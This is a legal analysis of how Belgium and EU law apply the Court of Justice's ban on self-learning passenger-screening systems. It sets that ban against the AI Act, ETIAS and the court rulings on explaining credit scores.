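In Belgium, where the case began, the Constitutional Court put the ban on self-learning systems into effect by interpreting the existing law. Many other countries were slow to act on the ruling as a whole. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came two years after the ruling and lets the police use self-learning systems under certain conditions, but the ruling is stricter for passenger screening.

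### The ban in Belgian law

The Belgian Constitutional Court decided the case on 12 October 2023, almost sixteen months after the Court of Justice's ruling. It annulled parts of the 2016 law, including the use of passenger data for monitoring by the intelligence services. It upheld most of the rest, on condition that the authorities follow the Court of Justice's interpretation of the Directive. Under that interpretation, according to the press release on *Judgment 131/2023* (2023), the Passenger Information Unit (PIU) may not use self-learning systems that can modify the assessment process without human intervention or review.

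The full French text of the Belgian Constitutional Court's judgment, *Arrêt n° 131/2023* (2023), is less clear, apparently because of a copying error. The judges copied the wording of paragraph 194 of the EU Court's ruling, but their sentence leaves out what the systems must not modify. The missing words, about the criteria and their weights, begin the next sentence, which deals with reasonable suspicion and discrimination. The error probably does not change the ban, since the judges refer expressly to the EU Court's ruling.

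It may matter more that the Belgian judges applied the ban to drawing up criteria, while the Court of Justice had written about the criteria that a PIU may use for screening. Read strictly, the Belgian version also covers the research stage, when analysts might use machine learning to find patterns in old records. But the judges kept the condition that the system must be able to make changes without human intervention and review. A model that only suggests patterns, which analysts then examine and turn into a fixed rule, does not meet that condition. The Belgian PIU can probably still use machine learning in this way, though it has a little less room for argument than PIUs elsewhere.

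The judges left it to the PIU to ensure that its technical methods for drawing up criteria stay within what is strictly necessary. The bill that followed the judgment in Parliament, *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 25 décembre 2016* (Verherstraeten, Rigot and colleagues, 2024), proposed new articles to replace the annulled provisions. Its explanatory notes also left the courts' other interpretations, including the ban on self-learning systems, to the PIU's procedures. The sponsors wrote that the PIU was already applying these interpretations, but they described the new procedures in the future tense.

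The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi modifiant la loi du 25 décembre 2016* (2024) records the bill's adoption on 2 May 2024. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Avis n° 107/2025* (2025) dates the resulting law to 16 May.

Internal procedures can include technical detail that a statute could not, and the PIU can revise them when its software changes. However, this means the PIU writes the rules that are supposed to restrain it, so their effectiveness depends heavily on whether its data protection officer and the supervisory authority actually inspect the programs.

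### Keeping flights and records in the system

Governments reacted quickly to the ruling's other limits. On 9 September 2022, less than three months after the judgment, the member state chairing the Council of the European Union circulated a discussion paper, *Improving compliance with the judgment in case C-817/19* (2022). The paper invited governments to discuss the ruling's legal and operational consequences and how every member state could comply.

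The Belgian judges accepted that Belgium could still screen all its flights within the EU, along with international trains and buses, because it faced a genuine terrorist threat. According to Verherstraeten and colleagues, the judges relied on Belgium's general threat level, which was two on a scale of four, the number of terrorism and extremism reports in 2022, the country's central location and its many international institutions. This seems generous to the government, since the location and institutions are more or less permanent, while the Court of Justice had allowed blanket coverage only for a limited time. The Belgian judges did require the legislature to review the law within three years, by October 2026.

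If the threat no longer justifies full coverage, Belgium will have to select particular routes. The bill's sponsors reported that the PIU had already developed a tool to select them, using a method that the European Commission had validated and several member states had adopted. A 2025 EU regulation on advance passenger information also contains criteria for choosing flights.

The sponsors went further on data retention, arguing that the same terrorist threat creates a risk associated with every passenger and so, while it lasts, justifies keeping everyone's data for up to five years. This is hard to reconcile with the Belgian judgment, which, according to the press release, allows five-year retention only for people who present a risk.

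The dispute about retention also affects machine learning. On the sponsors' view, a PIU could train a program on up to five years of ordinary passengers' records instead of six months. It could then compare several summers or test a new rule on past years' traffic. The ban on self-learning systems would still apply, but the PIU would have far more data for the kinds of machine learning that the ban may not cover.

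### What the data protection authorities have asked for

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has issued two statements on how member states should carry out the ruling. In *Statement 5/2022 on the implications of the CJEU judgement C-817/19* (December 2022), the Board considered it likely that PNR processing in "many, if not most" member states did not fully comply. It urged governments to act at once, through both legislation and practical measures at their PIUs.

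More than two years later, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) still found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts", although some states had begun to adapt. The Board issued a new version in July 2026 but changed only a footnote, so the assessment describes the position in March 2025. The Board also rejected general retention beyond six months, so it disagrees with the Belgian bill's sponsors.

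Neither statement mentions AI or self-learning systems. Both list the limits that the Board considers most relevant, which concern the purposes of screening, the link to air travel, flights within the EU and data retention. The Board does not explain its choice, but these limits may have seemed more urgent because they required many countries to change their existing practices, whereas a PIU without a self-learning system already complied with the ban.

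In its 2025 statement, the Board says passengers should receive enough information to question both the automated screening and the human review that follows. It repeats the Court's requirements on what judges and passengers must be able to examine. It also recommends that authorities set clear and precise rules, with procedural safeguards, for withholding information.

The Board does not say what a good explanation would contain, for example whether a general description of the program is enough or whether the passenger should also learn why the program picked them. It also does not discuss what a PIU should do if it cannot explain its own program.

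In another passage, the Board considers that the facts authorities use to target travellers must be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion before screening begins. This standard would be hard to meet with learned criteria. Suppose a model flags travellers who change their return flight because drug couriers often do so. The correlation may be real, but if 98 of every 100 people flagged are innocent, it is hard to call the suspicion against each of them reasonable. Taken literally, the Board's standard would also rule out many rules that officers write by hand. The Court's wording is looser, since the criteria must target people who "might" be under reasonable suspicion.

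### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses and sets detailed conditions for others, which it classes as high-risk.

One of the bans, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling here means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

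Whether this ban applies to passenger screening depends mostly on the word "solely". Screening against criteria is a form of profiling, and the exception for existing evidence hardly fits, because the criteria are meant to find people nobody yet suspects. A PIU could argue that a person reviews every hit, so the final assessment does not rest solely on profiling. A critic could reply that the program has already assessed the passenger's risk before the reviewer sees the case. The PIU's argument seems stronger if the reviewer can look at other information and often discards hits, and much weaker if the reviewer has only the score to rely on.

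If the ban does not apply, the rules for high-risk systems probably do. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police systems that assess a person's risk of offending or profile people when detecting crime, and border systems that assess travellers' security risk. Suppliers must manage the systems' risks, control the quality of the training data and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Authorities that use the systems must assign competent staff to oversee them.

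These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for police and border systems. The technical standards that suppliers need to show compliance were late. The law firm Cooley notes that the existing bans, including the one on crime prediction, kept their original date.

The high-risk rules will apply to a system already in service before 2 December 2027 only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A PIU could therefore introduce a screening model in 2027 and run it for more than two years before the high-risk rules apply. The PNR ruling already binds the PIU, with no transitional period.

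### Why the stricter rule still applies

The Act does not generally forbid self-learning systems, even in policing. It provides for some high-risk systems to keep learning after they enter service, and requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased results influence what it learns next. If suppliers describe in the original technical documentation and assessment how a system will change as it learns, those planned changes do not count as a substantial modification that requires a new assessment.

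For example, suppose a supplier sells a PIU a program that every night adjusts the points it gives for cash payment and late booking. If the supplier documents the adjustment method and its limits, and the program passes the assessment, the nightly changes could be acceptable under the Act. They would still be unlawful under the PNR ruling, because planning the method of change in advance does not make the resulting criteria "pre-determined".

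A PIU must comply with the ruling as well as the Act, so passing the Act's assessment would not make a self-learning screening program lawful. The Act is newer and deals specifically with AI, which might be a reason for it to prevail, but the PNR Directive is the more specific law on passenger screening. The Act was also not meant to authorise everything it does not ban. According to its preamble, classifying a system as high-risk does not mean that its use is lawful under other EU legislation. The Court's concerns about redress and discrimination also rest on the Charter, which outranks both laws.

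The ruling also covers simpler tools that the AI Act does not. A program that only applies rules written entirely by people is generally not an AI system under the Act. An analyst's scoring table may therefore fall outside the Act, but it must still meet the Court's conditions on discrimination, human review and redress.

The Court of Justice may have to decide how the two fit together. In his 2024 speech, Biltgen predicted that the Court would increasingly deal with AI in its daily work, including questions about how to interpret the AI Act and even whether it is valid.

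### Criteria fixed in advance outside the PNR system

The argument from the word "pre-determined" applies most easily to other laws that require criteria fixed in advance. The closest example is the automated analysis of telephone and internet data. Biltgen notes that *La Quadrature du Net* requires "pre-established" models and criteria for this analysis. The PNR Directive uses a different English adjective, but the French versions of both texts use *préétablis*. An intelligence service that let a program rewrite its own criteria for analysing such data would therefore face nearly the same objection as a PIU.

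ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa, also resembles PNR screening. Under its 2018 regulation, an algorithm compares applications with specific risk indicators, such as combinations of age range, nationality and place of residence. The regulation makes a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, responsible for defining, testing and revising these indicators. A program that revised them by itself would seem to bypass that unit, much as a self-learning program at a PIU bypasses the analysts. But the PNR ruling does not interpret the ETIAS regulation, so a court would have to reach this conclusion from the regulation's wording and the Charter.

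The AI Act gives AI components of the EU's large border and security databases, which it lists as including ETIAS, extra time to comply if they enter service before 2 August 2027. They have until 31 December 2030 under the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

Most police software is not governed by a comparable law. If a statute allows the police to analyse data without requiring criteria to be fixed beforehand, the argument from the word "pre-determined" does not apply.

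### A right to an explanation

The argument about effective remedies could apply well beyond passenger screening. Article 47 of the Charter applies wherever EU law gives people rights, and the Law Enforcement Directive gives people rights over personal data police process. Someone singled out by an opaque police program could therefore argue, as a passenger could, that they cannot challenge a result nobody can explain.

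Two later judgments show how the Court approaches unexplained scores, but both concern credit scoring under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. That law does not govern a PIU's own screening under the PNR Directive.

*SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, concerned a woman who was refused a loan by a German bank because of a credit agency's score. Biltgen recounts that the agency told her the score and roughly how it worked, but treated the data it had used and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the agency would not have had to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not have done so.

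In PNR screening, the PIU similarly produces the hit and the police act on it. The comparison is imperfect because a poor credit score led to a refusal in almost all cases, whereas PIU staff have discarded most hits. *SCHUFA* would become more relevant if reviewers began to accept a program's scores routinely, because the Court looked at how much the score influenced the decision in practice rather than who formally took it.

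The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The credit information she later received was favourable, which made the refusal harder to understand. In September 2024 Advocate General Richard de la Tour proposed that the credit agency should have to explain its method, its criteria and the weight of each criterion, but not hand over its algorithm. If the agency claimed trade secrecy, a court or supervisory authority should see the material and decide what the customer could have.

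The Court largely agreed in its judgment of 27 February 2025. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency regarded any information as secret, it would have to show that information to the authority or court, which would then balance the competing rights.

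A credit customer may be entitled to learn more than an air passenger about how they were assessed. The Advocate General wanted the customer to learn the criteria and their weights, but the police need not reveal their criteria to a passenger before the case reaches court. The PNR ruling's compromise seems the more likely model for most other police AI, because the police usually have more reason than a credit agency to keep their criteria secret.

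Neither credit case forbids opaque or self-learning models. The Court required the companies to provide an explanation. If it took the same approach to police AI outside passenger screening, the police could use a self-learning program as long as they could explain each result well enough for the person affected to challenge it. That condition would be hard to meet for many programs.

The German Constitutional Court also stopped short of banning self-learning systems. In February 2023 it ruled that provisions in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional because they allowed far-reaching data analysis without a high enough threshold. The provisions let the police combine and analyse data from their various databases to prevent crime. Citing the PNR ruling, the court warned that complex systems may move further and further from their original human programming as they learn, until people can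 hardly follow their results. In its view, this can make the intrusion into people's rights especially serious and so raise the standard the law must meet.
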